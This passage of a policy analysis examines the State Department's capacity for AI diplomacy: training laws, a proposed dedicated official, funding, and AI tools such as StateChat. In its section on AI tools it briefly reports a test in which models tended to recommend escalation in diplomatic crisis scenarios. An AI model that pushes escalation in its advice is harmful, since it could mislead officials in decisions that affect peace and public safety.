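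The Tech Diplomacy Training Act would add AI and other technical subjects to the introductory course for new Foreign Service officers, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 8212 (119th) Bill Overview*. That would raise the general level of knowledge slowly. An existing law requires a short course on new technologies for senior officials, which at least 20 percent of them should pass in the first year and another 10 percent each year until the total reaches 80 percent. At that pace the department would need seven years, and the AI part of the course would be badly out of date well before then.

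Another proposal is to give one official clear responsibility for a subject. A House bill of July 2026 would do this for biotechnology at the State Department (Bergeson and Hutton, 2026, *House Bill Would Establish Dedicated Biotechnology Official in State Department*). A similar post for AI would cost little and might reduce confusion among the offices that now share the subject, but only if the Treasury and the White House paid attention to whoever held it. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee has also approved a programme to help friendly governments buy American and allied technology. The department's cyber bureau would run it, which could take up the time of staff who might otherwise negotiate about AI risks.

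The administration's proposed cuts for fiscal 2027 make new positions harder to get. But the Congressional Research Service puts its request for the State Department and related programmes at $37.8 billion, and $25 million is less than 0.1% of that. A supporter in Congress could easily find the money, but would also have to make sure the department spent it on AI.

### Could AI tools replace the missing staff?

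The State Department has introduced its employees to generative AI much faster than it has hired people to negotiate about it. *How the State Department is Putting AI to Work*, Nextgov/FCW's summary of a webcast sponsored by technology companies, reports that the department has trained roughly 55,000 employees in two years and has its own chatbot, StateChat. It also cautions that "familiarity does not necessarily mean confidence", because employees have to learn when to question the answers. A proposed Post Data Program would encourage embassies to use AI and share data with Washington, according to congress.wiki's *Post Data and AI Pilot Program*.

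AI tools can take over a lot of diplomatic paperwork. *AI-Powered Diplomacy* (Slunkin, 2025) lists drafting speeches, analysing videos of UN debates, sorting consular emails and simulating negotiations. For AI diplomacy, a model could translate a new Chinese standard overnight, compare it with American test procedures and suggest questions for the next meeting. If such tools saved a 20-person team a quarter of its time, they would free up the equivalent of five people.

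fp21's *Should Diplomats Trust AI?* is more sceptical. It cites a test of leading models on 400 diplomatic crisis scenarios, which found that they tended to recommend escalation. It also cites a 2025 trial in which experienced programmers believed AI was making them faster, although they took 19 percent longer with it. Both results come from models that companies have since replaced with far better ones, so they say little about how well current tools perform. The programmers' misjudgement is a better reason for caution, because it suggests that the department should measure the time saved instead of asking employees whether they feel faster.

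fp21's other argument is that people need expertise to catch a model's mistakes, and that heavy use of AI may stop them from developing it. Better models will make fewer mistakes, but the remaining ones may be harder to notice. A wrong translation of "must report" as "may report" could change an agreement, and an officer who had never negotiated a text might not think to check it.

Slunkin expects AI to remain a tool for diplomats in the short term and not to replace the human core of their work. In talks about AI itself, the tool's limits are clearest where a government has to take responsibility. For example, only an authorized official, not StateChat, can promise China that the United States will send a warning. If an incident involved a chatbot's developer, officials would also need someone other than that company's model to judge how serious it was.
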